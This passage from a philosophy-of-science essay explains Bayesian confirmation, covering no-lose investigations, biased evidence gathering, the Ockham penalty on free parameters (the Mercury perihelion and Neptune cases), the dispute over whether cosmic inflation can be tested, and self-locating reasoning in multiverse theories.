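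Titelbaum adds a variation in which the king has to leave before the stories begin, and an earl tells him later that there were plenty of them. The king knows in advance what the earl will say and how he will say it. On a theory that allows no-lose investigations, a king who valued justified beliefs would still have a reason to go and hear the earl. Titelbaum finds this odd. The underlying idea is that an inquiry that can't undermine a claim can't support it either, and he traces this idea back through Robert Nozick and Popper to Francis Bacon.

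Both cases resemble the confession under torture in terms of probability. Giacomo was certain to tell stories whether or not the rumour was true, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the king should not change his mind. Roxanne was certain to conclude that the gauge matched the tank, so her conclusion gives her no evidence about the gauge.

There are exceptions. Someone may have evidence for p and also know something that cancels it. If she knows that she will remember the evidence but forget what cancels it, she can foresee that she will have justification for p later, though she has none now. Titelbaum also excludes claims whose truth depends on who makes them or when. On Saturday, a person can rationally be certain that "today is Sunday" is false and that she will believe it tomorrow.

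Titelbaum shows that a theory of justification can rule out no-lose investigations in several ways. It can deny that we always have justification for what follows from our justified beliefs, which blocks Roxanne's deduction. Or it can hold that people who lack justification for a claim always have justification for believing that they lack it. On this second view, if the king ended the evening without justification for believing the rumour, he could notice this, remember that he would have had justification if the rumour were true, and infer that the rumour was false. But then he would have found evidence against the rumour, which we assumed he knew he couldn't find.

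### Fishing for compliments

A no-lose investigation is an extreme case, and someone who wants to believe something might settle for a milder bias. Derek Parfit suggested that people who want to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid those by atheists. Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that even this doesn't work for people who know what they are doing and respond properly to their evidence. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards p if the expected change in the support for p, averaged over the possible results, is positive.

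Salow compares the one-sided reader to a juror who has just heard the prosecution. The juror knew that the prosecution would present only damning facts, and would have expected a fairly strong case even against an innocent defendant. The case therefore raises the probability of guilt only if it is stronger than the juror expected, and lowers it if it is weaker. Likewise, a reader who picks up a creationist book already expects it to contain some facts that are awkward for evolutionary theory. If those facts are less awkward than expected, the book will make the reader more confident of evolution. Parfit's method may well work on real people, but only because they forget to account for how they chose their reading.

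It is no better to ask a friend to speak only if you are popular, because you would then have to treat silence as bad news. The list of outcomes has to include nothing happening.

A subtler way to try to guarantee support for a theory is to choose when to stop collecting data. Suppose we know that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and we decide to toss it until heads are in the lead. Salow argues that this doesn't guarantee a result in favour of bias, even though heads will eventually lead, because a small lead after many tosses is evidence of fairness. If the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time and we stop after one toss, which lands heads, the Bayes factor is 1.2 to 1 in favour of bias. If we stop after 99 tosses, with 50 heads and 49 tails, it is about 6 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. The result favours bias if we stop by the ninth toss, and fairness if we stop at the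 eleventh or later. Even a fair coin gives a result that favours bias about three times in four, but never by more than 1.2 to 1. The longer sequences are rarer, but they offset this by favouring fairness, sometimes much more strongly.

### When the outcomes overlap

The proof assumes that no two of the possible outcomes can occur together and that the list of outcomes is complete. Some philosophers hold views of evidence on which the first assumption fails.

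In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das describes someone who is 99% confident that a wall is red and made of sandalwood. They give a 0.5% chance each to its being white sandalwood under a red light and its being ordinary red wood with sandalwood perfume on it. In all three cases, the wall will look red and smell of sandalwood. On one popular view, when we see a red wall, our evidence includes the fact that it is red, but when a red light fools us, we lack such evidence and have no hint that we lack it. The same applies to smelling sandalwood.

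If the wall is red sandalwood, the person then learns both facts and becomes certain. If it is white sandalwood, the person learns only that it is sandalwood, which rules out perfumed ordinary wood and raises the probability of red sandalwood from 99% to about 99.5%. If it is perfumed ordinary wood, the person learns only that it is red, which also raises the probability to about 99.5%, so every outcome confirms the hypothesis.

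The proof does not apply here because "the wall is sandalwood" is also true when the wall is both red and sandalwood. The three possible pieces of evidence overlap, so their probabilities add up to 2.98 instead of 1. If the person instead updates on the fact that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood, which was certain to happen, the probability stays at 99%.

Das thinks the example is a problem for the principle that it is always rational to collect and use free evidence. Salow thinks such examples show that the view of evidence is wrong. If it were right, you could ask a friend who knows whether you are popular to paint a white wall red if you are, and to shine a red light on it if you aren't. Looking at the wall could then prove that you are popular but could never count against your being popular. Salow's conclusion seems more plausible, because nobody would be reassured by looking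 at that wall.

Dorst raises a more difficult challenge in *Rational Polarization*. Dorst accepts that the prior must equal the average posterior whenever we update on exclusive outcomes and can always tell what we have learned. But evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it. In Dorst's example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make an English word. The probability that it can is 50%, and if it can, she has an even chance of finding the word.

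If Haley finds a word, she should be certain there is one. On the standard account, if she doesn't find one, her confidence should drop to 1/3, so the average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Dorst thinks she may also be responding to a vague sense of whether the string looks like a word, without being sure whether she has that sense or how much to trust it. In Dorst's simplified model, her confidence should drop to 1/3 if there is no word, but rise to 2/3 if there is a word that she failed to find. The average is then 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1, or about 58%, so Haley can expect her confidence to rise.

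If Dorst is right, the exact balance can fail for reasonable people, but that wouldn't help Spee's judges. Haley's confidence still falls when there is no word. Dorst counts an update as rational only if the person would be willing beforehand to let their later opinions make their decisions. Someone who was 50% confident and knew that every outcome would raise their confidence to at least 60% would not be willing, because their later self would pay 55 for a ticket they now value at 50. So even by Dorst's more generous standard, no hypothesis can gain support from every possible outcome.

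### Likelihoods chosen after the fact

The theorem describes a person's opinions over time only if the person updates by Bayes' rule, moving to P(H|E) on learning E and keeping the likelihoods fixed. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that we should sometimes depart from the rule, because learning that E is true may also change our views about what makes it true. In many such cases we could probably list the different ways E could be true as separate outcomes, and the theorem would then apply to the longer list.

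People who adjust a theory after the fact also break the rule, but less defensibly. Suppose the judge sees a frightened prisoner and reasons that witches have guilty consciences, so P(fear|witch) is 0.8. If P(fear|innocent) is still 0.6, the probability of guilt rises from 0.2 to 0.25. If she had been calm, he would have reasoned that witches put on a bold front, so P(calm|witch) is 0.8. Since an innocent woman is calm with probability 0.4, the probability of guilt would have risen to 0.33. Each calculation is correct on its own, but the probabilities that a witch is frightened and that she is calm add up to 1.6, when they should add up to 1.

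As with any adjustable theory, the judge can't calculate a likelihood for "she is a witch" until he specifies how common frightened and calm witches are. Suppose he thinks that half of all witches are always frightened and the other half always calm. Then P(fear|witch) is 0.5, which is lower than the 0.6 for innocent women. Fear now slightly lowers the probability of guilt, to about 0.17, and calm raises it to about 0.24.

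This is why Yudkowsky thinks scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. A judge who had to write down both likelihoods before visiting the prisoner would immediately see that they add up to more than 1.

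## How a vague theory fares against a precise one

A theory's probabilities must add up to 1, so the more probability it gives to outcomes that don't happen, the less it can give to the one that does. A vague theory therefore loses support relative to any rival that gave the actual result a higher probability, as the vague theory of the die did when the die showed a six. But a precise theory loses much more support when its predictions fail, so precision helps a theory only if its predictions are good.

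### Twenty yes/no observations

Suppose a clinic gives 20 patients a drug and records whether each one improves. A precise theory predicts "yes" for some patients and "no" for the others, and gives each prediction a probability of 0.9. A vague theory gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each for every patient. Both treat the patients as independent. If h of the 20 predictions come true, the Bayes factor for the precise theory against the vague one is:

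(0.9<sup>h</sup> × 0.1<sup>20−h</sup>) / 0.5<sup>20</sup> = 1.8<sup>h</sup> / 5<sup>20−h</sup>

Each hit multiplies the odds on the precise theory by 1.8, and each miss divides them by 5. With 18 hits out of 20, the precise theory leads by about 1,570 to 1. With 12 hits, the vague theory leads by about 340 to 1, even though 12 is slightly better than guessing. The precise theory leads only if there are at least 15 hits.

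The 20 patients can produce just over a million different sequences of results, and the vague theory gives each of them the same probability, a little under one in a million. The precise theory puts about 99% of its probability on the 2% of sequences that match at least 15 of its predictions. The results favour the precise theory if they match at least 15 of its predictions, and the vague theory otherwise. This comparison is fair to both theories, because the results will favour the precise theory about 99% of the time if it is true, and the vague theory about 98% of the time if that one is true.

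Being more precise than its accuracy justifies doesn't help a theory either. Suppose a third theory makes the same 20 predictions but gives each a probability of 0.99. With 18 hits, the odds favor it over the vague theory by only about 88 to 1, because each miss now divides the odds by 50. One miss would refute a theory that was certain of its predictions.

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, give a more practical example. Publishers of printed mathematical tables once had to guard against copying. Suppose a compiler works out 1,000 sines to five decimal places and rounds them to four. About 100 of them end in a 5, and the compiler rounds each of these up or down at random. If a competitor's table has the same pattern of roundings, the probability of that match is 1 if the competitor copied, but 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, if the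 competitor worked independently. The match therefore strongly favours copying, even though independent work is compatible with every possible pattern.

### Theories with free parameters

Many scientific theories include a number that has to be estimated from the data. Suppose that under a fourth theory of the drug, the 20 predictions come true at some constant rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand. If 18 predictions come true, the best-fitting rate is 0.9, and at that rate the theory fits exactly as well as the precise one.

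A Bayesian comparison doesn't use the best setting. It uses the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability the theory gives to the data, averaged over the parameter values it allows and weighted by their prior. For a theory T with a parameter θ and data D:

P(D|T) = ∫ P(D|θ, T) × p(θ|T) dθ

In this example, the average is 1/21, or about 0.048, for every possible number of hits from 0 to 20. The precise theory gives 18 hits a probability of about 0.285, so it leads the theory with the free parameter by 6 to 1, even though both fit the result equally well. But leaving the rate open helps when the precise theory predicts poorly. With 12 hits, the theory with the free parameter would lead the precise theory by about 134 to 1, though it would trail the vague one by about 2.5 to 1.

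For a single parameter with a fairly flat prior, the marginal likelihood roughly equals the likelihood at the best setting multiplied by the fraction of the allowed range that fits the data about that well. If only a hundredth of the range fits, the theory's marginal likelihood is about 100 times lower than its likelihood at the best setting. Statisticians call this penalty an automatic form of Ockham's razor, the maxim that an explanation should be no more complicated than it needs to be.

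The automatic penalty applies even if the simple theory and the complicated one start out equally probable. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys (not to be confused with William Jefferys) had instead suggested in 1921 that laws with fewer adjustable parameters should start with higher priors. Jefferys and Berger add that the penalty isn't fully automatic, because somebody still has to say how probable the different parameter values are.

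### Mercury's orbit

Their main example is the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, moves forward slightly with each orbit. By the early twentieth century, astronomers could account for most of this movement, but about 43 seconds of arc per century remained unexplained after they allowed for the pull of the other planets. They proposed that the cause was an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, or rings of matter around the sun, or a slight flattening of the sun itself. Simon Newcomb suggested that gravity might not weaken with exactly the square of the distance. Each proposal contained at least one quantity that its supporters could adjust to give the right answer. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, gave very nearly the right answer with nothing to adjust.

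Jefferys and Berger take their data from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University who was arguing against relativity. Poor gave the unexplained movement as 41.6 ± 1.4 seconds of arc per century, which they interpret as a standard deviation of 2.0, and reported Einstein's prediction as 42.9. If relativity is correct, the probability density at 41.6 is about 0.16. (A density replaces a probability here because the measurement can take any value on a continuous scale.)

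It is harder to say how probable the observed value was under the "fudged" Newtonian theory, since its supporters could have fitted almost any value. Jefferys and Berger ask what an astronomer should have expected before seeing the data. Newton's law had worked very well, so small departures from it were more probable than large ones, and the movement could have been forwards or backwards. An effect as large as 100 seconds of arc would also have noticeably disturbed Venus, the earth and Mars. They therefore give the adjustable term a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50. With measurement error added, the density at 41.6 is about 0.0056. The Bayes factor is 0.16/0.0056, or 28.6 to 1 before rounding, in favour of relativity.

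The standard deviation of 50 is open to challenge, but changing it doesn't help Newton's theory much. With a standard deviation of 10, the observed value would be far out in the tail, and the evidence would favour relativity by about 17,000 to 1. With 500, Newton's theory would spread its probability so thinly that the ratio would be about 200 to 1. The比 most favourable choice for Newton's theory is close to 41.6, and even then the evidence favours relativity by 27.76 to 1. Jefferys and Berger also drop the assumption of a normal distribution and find that the ratio is at least 15 to 1 for any prior that is symmetric about zero and falls away on both sides.

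A Newtonian could do better by breaking those conditions and concentrating the prior on 41.6. The fudged theory would then beat relativity by about 1.2 to 1, but nobody had a reason to choose 41.6 before measuring it. A less blatant way to fit the theory to the result is to update the prior on the data and then average the likelihood of the same data over the updated distribution. Relativity's lead would then be about 1.1 to 1, down from 28.6 to 1. *Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past*, an article on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, criticises such "posterior Bayes factors" because they use the data twice and so favour the more complex model.

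### Neptune and Vulcan

An added assumption can also make a theory more credible, as the assumption of an unseen planet beyond Uranus did for Newton's theory. *Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) uses this case and that of Mercury to reinterpret falsification. On this account, an observation that conflicts with a theory never refutes it by itself. Scientists judge a theory together with its auxiliary assumptions, and they eliminate it when its posterior probability becomes negligible compared with a rival's.

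Costa's treatment of Uranus follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose we already have a proposed position for the new planet, so we know the pattern of deviations it would cause but not how strong they would be. The Bayes factor for Newton's theory with the planet against Newton's theory without it is:

B = (1 + λ)<sup>−1/2</sup> × exp[½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²]

Here z measures how closely the observed deviations follow the predicted pattern, in units of the noise, and λ grows with the range of strengths that the hypothesis allows. If λ is 100, the factor containing the square root divides the odds by about 10, which is the penalty for the free parameter. If z is only 2, the improvement in fit multiplies the odds by about 7, which is too little to offset the penalty. If z is 5, it multiplies them by about 240,000, and the odds favor the planet by roughly 24,000 to 1. According to Costa and Jaynes,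 the match for Uranus was so good that a new planet was virtually certain before anyone saw it.

The formula takes the planet's position as given, so it doesn't adjust for the search through many possible positions. The calculation therefore probably overstates slightly how much support the astronomers of the 1840s had for their hypothesis. But they soon had independent evidence, because Johann Galle pointed a telescope where Urbain Le Verrier had told him to look and found the planet.

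For Mercury, Costa uses an observed value of 43 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and allows Vulcan's effect a standard deviation of 20. On these figures, relativity leads by about 400 to 1. But astronomers had spent decades looking for Vulcan without a confirmed sighting. Costa treats the failed searches as a further measurement of zero effect, with a standard deviation of 5. An effect of 43 is then almost nine standard deviations from what the Vulcan hypothesis predicts, and relativity's lead grows to between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> to 1.

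The exact size of that number means little, since it depends on the shape of a normal curve nine standard deviations from its centre. It also applies only to Vulcan, and the other Newtonian proposals needed separate arguments. (Jeffreys replied to Poor in 1921 that there wasn't enough matter near the sun for the ring theory.) But the contrast with Neptune seems right. Astronomers proposed both unseen planets to save Newton's theory, and further observations supported Neptune but counted heavily against Vulcan.

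This also partly explains why an ad hoc rescue should count against a theory. An adjustment that fits the data only with a very specific setting lowers the theory's marginal likelihood relative to a rival that needed no adjustment. If the adjustment has good independent support, or fits many observations with one setting, this reduction may be small compared with what the theory gains.

### Does the penalty come from the priors?

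The philosopher Kevin Kelly doesn't think this shows that simple theories are more likely to be true. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) compares using Ockham's razor to find the truth with reading the temperature from a thermometer that has no mercury in it. The razor always points to the simple theory, however complex the truth is, so it is hard to see how we could learn anything about the truth from it.

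To show where the Bayesian penalty comes from, Kelly considers a simple theory S that can be true in only one way, and a complex theory C that can be true in k different ways, C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>k</sub>. It seems fair to give S and C a prior of 1/2 each, and to divide C's half equally among its versions, so that each gets 1/(2k). Now suppose we observe something that S and one version of C, say C<sub>3</sub>, both entail, and that every other version of C rules out. S is now k times as probable as C, because 1/2 divided by 1/(2k) is k.

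Kelly objects that C<sub>3</sub> explains the observation exactly as well as S does, and ends up less probable only because we gave it a lower prior. We could just as well have given each of the k + 1 specific possibilities a prior of 1/(k + 1), and S and C<sub>3</sub> would then have ended up equally probable. Kelly's general point is that treating blue and not-blue equally means treating blue, red and yellow unequally, so a Bayesian always has to choose some bias.

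Kelly is right that the observation doesn't distinguish S from C<sub>3</sub>, and that probability theory doesn't require the two theories to start with equal probabilities. But giving the specific possibilities equal weights doesn't change the Bayes factor for S against C, which is still k. With those weights, C starts with a probability of k/(k + 1) and S with 1/(k + 1), so the initial odds favor C by k to 1. The observation brings both probabilities to 1/2.

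The head start needed can be enormous. Suppose C has one version for each possible sequence of results for the 20 patients. To stay level with a rival that correctly predicts all 20 results, C would have to start out about a million times as probable as the rival. With 40 patients, it would have to start out about a trillion times as probable. The biophysicist Ilya Nemenman (2015) argues more generally, in *A mathematical framework for falsifiability*, that a falsifiable theory that keeps fitting the data will eventually beat an unfalsifiable one unless the unfalsifiable one had "astronomically higher" prior odds.

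Someone might have good reason to favour C that strongly, but they would have to say so beforehand and could no longer call themselves neutral between the theories. The way C divides its probability among its versions, by contrast, affects the Bayes factor itself. For Mercury, the conclusion held under any reasonable division. Cosmologists find it much harder to agree on a division for inflation.

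### The dispute over cosmic inflation

Cosmic inflation is the hypothesis that the very early universe briefly expanded at an accelerating rate. It would help explain why space is so nearly flat, why matter is spread so evenly, and where the slight unevenness that grew into galaxies came from. Well over a hundred models describe how it might have happened, and they predict different things.

In 2014, the team behind the BICEP2 telescope announced a signal that looked like gravitational waves from the early universe. It later turned out to have another source. The physicist Paul Steinhardt complained that inflation, at least in the version that leads to a multiverse, was flexible enough to explain either a positive or a negative result. Gubitosi, Lagos and colleagues (2015) make a similar complaint in *Bayesian evidence and predictivity of the inflationary paradigm*, that the BICEP2 data,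 taken at face value, contradicted earlier data from the Planck satellite, yet people advertised both as proof of inflation.

Nemenman thinks ordinary Bayesian comparison can already deal with this. At the extreme, an unfalsifiable theory gives every possible data set the same probability, 1 divided by the number of possible data sets. A theory that rules some of them out has more probability left for the rest, and the difference grows with each new experiment. In the clinic, a record of 36 hits out of 40 would raise the precise theory's lead from 1,570:1 to about 2.5 million:1. Falsifiability then doesn't need to be a separate requirement. Nemenman also notes that inflation is incompatible with some possible universes, and hopes that physicists will settle the argument by calculating the likelihoods.

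This argument works well for vague theories but is less convincing for theories that assign no probabilities. Nemenman argues that Bayesian comparison favours evolution over creationism on the fossil record, because evolution could not produce rabbits in the Precambrian. This comparison assumes that creationism assigns equal probability to every possible fossil record. But Sober's minimal version of the design hypothesis doesn't assign a probability to any of them until someone adds assumptions about the designer.

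A related difficulty is that the likelihood of inflation as a whole is a weighted sum, as Dawid and McCoy explain in *Testability and Viability*. For each model, we multiply the probability it gives to the data by the probability of that model if inflation is true, and then add up the results. We can learn about the first probability from observations, but the second, which serves as the weight, has to come from somewhere else. Steinhardt, Anna Ijjas and Abraham Loeb argued that the models that best fit the Planck data are improbable by inflation's own standards, so the data count against inflation. Alan Guth and other defenders replied that nobody knows enough to assign such weights, and that it is enough for at least one well-motivated model to agree with observation.

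Guth's standard is a reasonable test of whether inflation is still viable. It doesn't measure how much support inflation has, because any theory with enough versions will meet it. Dawid and McCoy agree with Guth that inflation is scientific, but conclude that there is currently no basis for significant empirical confirmation of inflation as a whole, partly because it can generate so many models. They think cosmologists may have other, indirect grounds for trusting it.

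Theorists are still producing new models. *Starobinsky Inflation and the Latest CMB Data* (2025) examines whether one of the best-known models is in "subtle tension" with recent measurements, including those from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope. *Beyond the Starobinsky model after ACT* (2025) cites papers on modified versions of this model that, according to their titles, "can explain" the telescope's results, and *Two-parameter continuous deformation of Starobinsky inflation* (2026) adds two parameters to bridge the gap between data sets. This is legitimate, and one of these modifications could turn out to be correct, as the prediction of Neptune was. But each new parameter carries a penalty in marginal likelihood, and a good fit after the adjustment doesn't show that the improvement outweighs the penalty.

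Some comparisons are easier to make. In *Bayes' Theorem, Inflation, and the Ekpyrotic Universe*, Wraga and Goldberg (2022) compared one inflation model, Higgs inflation, with ten models in which the universe slowly contracted and then bounced. The bouncing models have more parameters, and even the best of them did worse than Higgs inflation.

### Is the ordinary penalty too mild?

Gubitosi and colleagues accept Bayesian comparison for choosing between models of inflation, but they think it penalizes vagueness far too lightly when used to judge inflation as a whole.

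They illustrate this with a toy example. An experiment measures a quantity with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02. The precise model predicts that the true value is exactly 0.5. The vague model says only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally probable. If the measurement misses 0.5 by m standard deviations, and isn't too close to 0 or 1, the Bayes factor for the precise model is:

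B = [1 / (0.02 × √(2π))] × exp(−m²/2) ≈ 20 × exp(−m²/2)

If its prediction is exactly right, the precise model leads by only about 20 to 1, and it falls behind once the prediction misses by about 2.4 standard deviations. Gubitosi and colleagues consider a measurement of 0.4, a miss of five standard deviations, which leaves the precise model trailing by about 13,000 to 1. Its marginal likelihood falls exponentially as the miss grows, whereas a vague model that doubles its range only halves its marginal likelihood. They conclude that being unpredictive is an advantage, and compare the Bayes factor to playing the lottery, where a player improves the chance of winning by covering more numbers. In their view, a good theory should succeed after taking a real risk of failing.

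They go further in the abstract, claiming that the Bayes factor always favours models that are difficult to falsify. But in their own example, it favours the precise model whenever the measurement falls within 2.4 standard deviations of that model's prediction. If the precise model is true, this will happen more than 98% of the time, and a miss of at least five standard deviations will happen less than once in a million experiments, so it seems right to penalise such a miss heavily. The reward of 20 to 1 is for a single prediction. Rewards for independent predictions multiply, so five perfect hits of this kind would put the precise theory ahead by about 3 million to 1.

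### Predictivity

To strengthen the penalty, Gubitosi and colleagues define a quantity they call *predictivity*. It depends on how a theory would have fared if the data had been different:

1. Choose a range of results that the experiment might plausibly have given, and treat every result in it as equally probable.
2. Work out the theory's marginal likelihood for each of those results.
3. Find the share of the range in which the marginal likelihood is high, meaning above some chosen fraction of its maximum.
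4. Subtract that share from 1.

A predictivity P<sub>r</sub> near 1 means the theory would have done badly with most possible results, and one near 0 means it would have done well with almost any of them. The theory's prior is then set proportional to exp[−(1 − P<sub>r</sub>)²/P<sub>r</sub>²]. This factor is close to 1 for a highly predictive theory and falls extremely fast as P<sub>r</sub> approaches 0.

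For the toy example, they use a range of 1.2 and report predictivities of 0.953 for the precise model and 0.054 for the vague one. The precise model had missed by five standard deviations and was trailing by 13,000 to 1, but these predictivities put it ahead by a factor of e<sup>297</sup>, or about 10<sup>129</sup>. The 0.054 looks like a slip. The vague model does well over about 1.01 of the 1.2 range, so by their definition its predictivity should be about 0.155. The precise model would then lead by only about 500 million to 1, and would stay ahead until it missed by about eight standard deviations.

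This result is hard to accept as a verdict on which model is true. It also depends heavily on the plausible range, as Gubitosi and colleagues acknowledge. If that range were 2 instead of 1.2, the vague model's predictivity would rise to about 0.49, and the comparison would again favor it by about 4,700 to 1. They also acknowledge that their method adds a layer of subjectivity to the usual one.

They then apply the method to 85 of the simpler inflation models, using two observable quantities. One is the strength of primordial gravitational waves relative to the ripples in density, and the other is how the strength of those ripples varies with their size. The predictivities run from 0.285 to 0.976, with Higgs inflation at 0.726. Most of the models are similar enough that the new prior barely changes their ranking, but the least predictive one goes from trailing Higgs inflation by about 10 to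 1 on the Bayes factor alone to trailing it by about 4,600 to 1. The most predictive model fits the data very poorly, and its high score partly reflects where the chosen range of results ends.

Inflation as a whole scores at most 0.31. A result picked at random from the range would therefore have had at least a 69% chance of suiting it. Gubitosi and colleagues expect that the true predictivity is lower still, because they left out more complicated models that cover more of the range. They compare inflation with two other theories:

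| Compared with inflation as a whole | Its predictivity | Its lead on the Bayes factor alone | Its lead with the new prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs inflation, treated as a theory of its own | 0.726 | about 2.5 to 1 | about 300 to 1 |
| A theory in which light and gravity travel at different speeds | 0.591 | about 1.2 to 1 | about 100 to 1 |

The Higgs comparison rests on the hypothetical assumption that some discovery outside cosmology had singled out Higgs inflation in advance. Gubitosi and colleagues actually picked the model after seeing the data, and they say that doing this in earnest would be "borderline fraudulent". Without such a discovery, the 300 to 1 can't be a ratio of ordinary probabilities, because Higgs inflation is one version of inflation and so can't be more probable than inflation as a whole.

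### Truth or usefulness

Two physicists replied on their blogs within a few weeks. In *Falisifiability versus Testability in Cosmology*, Peter Coles, writing as telescoper (2015), rejected the claim that the Bayes factor always favours unfalsifiable models, and argued that the emphasis on falsifiability was a mistake. For Coles, the important question is whether evidence can make a theory more or less probable, and a theory for which it can doesn't predict every result equally well. Coles agreed that inflation as a whole is hard to test at present. We know almost nothing about conditions before inflation, or about how to assign probabilities to its many models, so it is very hard to say how probable inflation makes any observation. But a theory can be testable before anyone is able to test it, and Coles thought the solution was better experiments.

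In a blunter reply, *I'll take Bayes over Popper any day* (2015), Ted Bunn accused Gubitosi and colleagues of reasoning backwards by changing the priors until Bayes' theorem gave inflation the worse result they wanted. Bunn recommends asking, wherever they say that a method "should" penalise something, what kind of "should" they mean. Inflation may have occurred whether or not the theory meets anyone's standard of falsifiability.

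Bunn seems right about the new prior, if we read it as the probability that the theory is true. Gubitosi and colleagues justify it by saying that testability ought to matter as much as fitting the data. That might be a good reason to prefer working on a testable theory, since a cosmologist who spends ten years on one is more likely to learn something, but it isn't a reason to think the theory is true. Kelly calls this kind of inference "wishful thinking." The truth may not be easy to test, even if it would be convenient if it were.

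The ordinary Bayesian penalty might be wishful in the same way. Nemenman concedes an "uncomfortable possibility" that it could lead us to reject a true theory that happens to be unfalsifiable. In Kelly's example, this would happen if the true version of C were C<sub>3</sub>, which matches everything that S predicts. The data would then favour S over C by k to 1, and no further observation of the same kind would correct the mistake.

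But this kind of bad luck is rare, and probability theory limits how often it can happen. Consider all the results that would favour S over C by at least 20 to 1. C gives each of them at most a twentieth of the probability that S does. Since the probabilities that S gives them can't add up to more than 1, those that C gives them can't add up to more than 1/20. So if C is true, with the probabilities it assigned in advance, the chance that the data will mislead us that badly is at most 5%. For a lead of 1,000 to 1, the chance is at most 0.1%. The predictivity prior has no such guarantee. In the toy example, even with the vague model's predictivity corrected to 0.155, it would favour the precise model by at least 20 to 1 about 30% of the time if the vague model were true.

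## Theories on which every outcome happens somewhere

A vague theory is at a disadvantage because it spreads its probability over many outcomes, so each one gets only a small share. Some theories in cosmology seem to avoid this disadvantage. If the universe is large and varied enough, someone somewhere makes every possible observation. "Somebody observes E" then has a probability of 1 whatever E is, and it is hard to see how any observation could count for or against the theory.

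### Somebody sees it

In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) explains how every possible observation could be made somewhere. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off random radiation, and each has a tiny probability of emitting any given object, including a human brain in a particular state. If space is infinite and contains infinitely many black holes, then for any experience we specify, the probability is 1 that some brain somewhere has it. Random collisions in a cloud of gas would eventually produce such brains too.

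Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin, the measured value, and a rival puts it at 3.1. If both theories imply a world big enough that every possible observation occurs somewhere, both imply that somebody measures 2.7. On the rival theory, those people are deluded or live in a very unusual region, but they exist. The Bayes factor for "somebody measures 2.7" is therefore 1, and the satellite measurements gave us no evidence about the radiation's temperature.

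Duhem showed that people can protect a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption. Theories on which every outcome happens somewhere raise a more serious problem, because they give the evidence the same probability even when nobody changes anything. Insisting that our observations are accurate doesn't help, since the same random processes also produce working instruments and local surroundings for them to measure.

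When we compare a big world with a small one, "somebody observes E" is misleading evidence. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, imagine someone who assigns a probability of one in a million to there being 10<sup>100</sup> universes and the rest to there being only one. This person reads a 410-page book of random letters. It is extremely unlikely that anyone would ever read that exact text in a single universe, but nearly 10<sup>100</sup> times more likely that someone would in 10<sup>100</sup> universes. If the evidence is only that somebody reads it, the odds on the many universes rise to about 10<sup>94</sup> to 1. Any other book of gibberish would have had the same effect, and so would a history of the Napoleonic wars.

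The outcomes overlap here, as they did in the case of the sandalwood wall, so this only looks like confirmation by every possible outcome. "Somebody reads this book" and "somebody reads that one" can both be true. If either statement were false, that would count against the theory that there are many universes, but nobody could ever observe that no one anywhere reads a certain book.

### Reasoning as a random observer

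Bostrom's remedy uses the fact that *we* measure 2.7, which is a stronger statement than that somebody does. To give this statement a likelihood, he proposes the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in a suitable reference class. The probability that I observe E, if a theory is true, is then the share of observers in the class who observe E according to that theory.

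Suppose two theories both imply that a trillion observers measure some constant, and that each of them gets either a low or a high value. On theory A, 90% get the low value, and on theory B, 30% do. The theories agree about everything else. Both imply that somebody gets the low value and that somebody gets the high value. But by self-sampling, the probability that I get the low value is 0.9 on A and 0.3 on B, so getting it favours A by a Bayes factor of 3. Getting the high value favours B by a factor of 7.

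If the theories start out equally probable, a low value raises A to 75% and a high value lowers it to 12.5%. The overall probability of a low value is 0.6, so A's expected probability after the observation is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as before it, as the theorem about averages requires. Theory A still implies that every outcome happens somewhere, but it can now lose support. In the case of the microwave background, observers who are deluded or freakishly placed are such a tiny minority that a reading of 2.7 very strongly favours the right theory.

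Bostrom offers self-sampling as a rule about belief, not as a claim that a random process assigned us to our bodies. He tests it on a case in which God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. If the coin lands heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. If it lands tails, two have white beards and one has a black beard. Someone who knows all this looks in a mirror and sees a black beard. It seems right for them to become two-thirds confident of heads, and self-sampling gives that answer. Learning only that somebody has a black beard would leave the probability at one half, because that was certain either way.

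### Typical of what?

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, object to this way of reasoning. They compare a theory on which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter with a theory on which none do. Suppose the first theory implies a thousand jovians for every human. If I reason as if I were chosen at random from all the intelligent beings in the solar system, the probability that I am human is 1/1,001 on the first theory and 1 on the second. I could be fairly sure that Jupiter has no intelligent life without looking at it.

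Hartle and Srednicki call this the "selection fallacy". They argue that we shouldn't calculate as though a random process had picked us from a class, because we have no evidence that one did. They add that if noticing that one is human were a random draw, the two of them would have made two draws and could square the factor, raising the odds against jovians to about a million to 1.

Hartle and Srednicki propose using as evidence only the fact that at least one observer has our data. Their model is a universe that goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose that on one theory all 1,000 cycles are red, on the other only 20 are, and we see red. If each cycle has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an observer, seeing red favours the all-red theory by about 50 to 1, because that theory offers 50 times as many chances for someone to see red. But if each cycle has an even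 chance of containing an observer, somebody almost certainly sees red on either theory, so our observation barely favours one over the other. Hartle and Srednicki accept this result.
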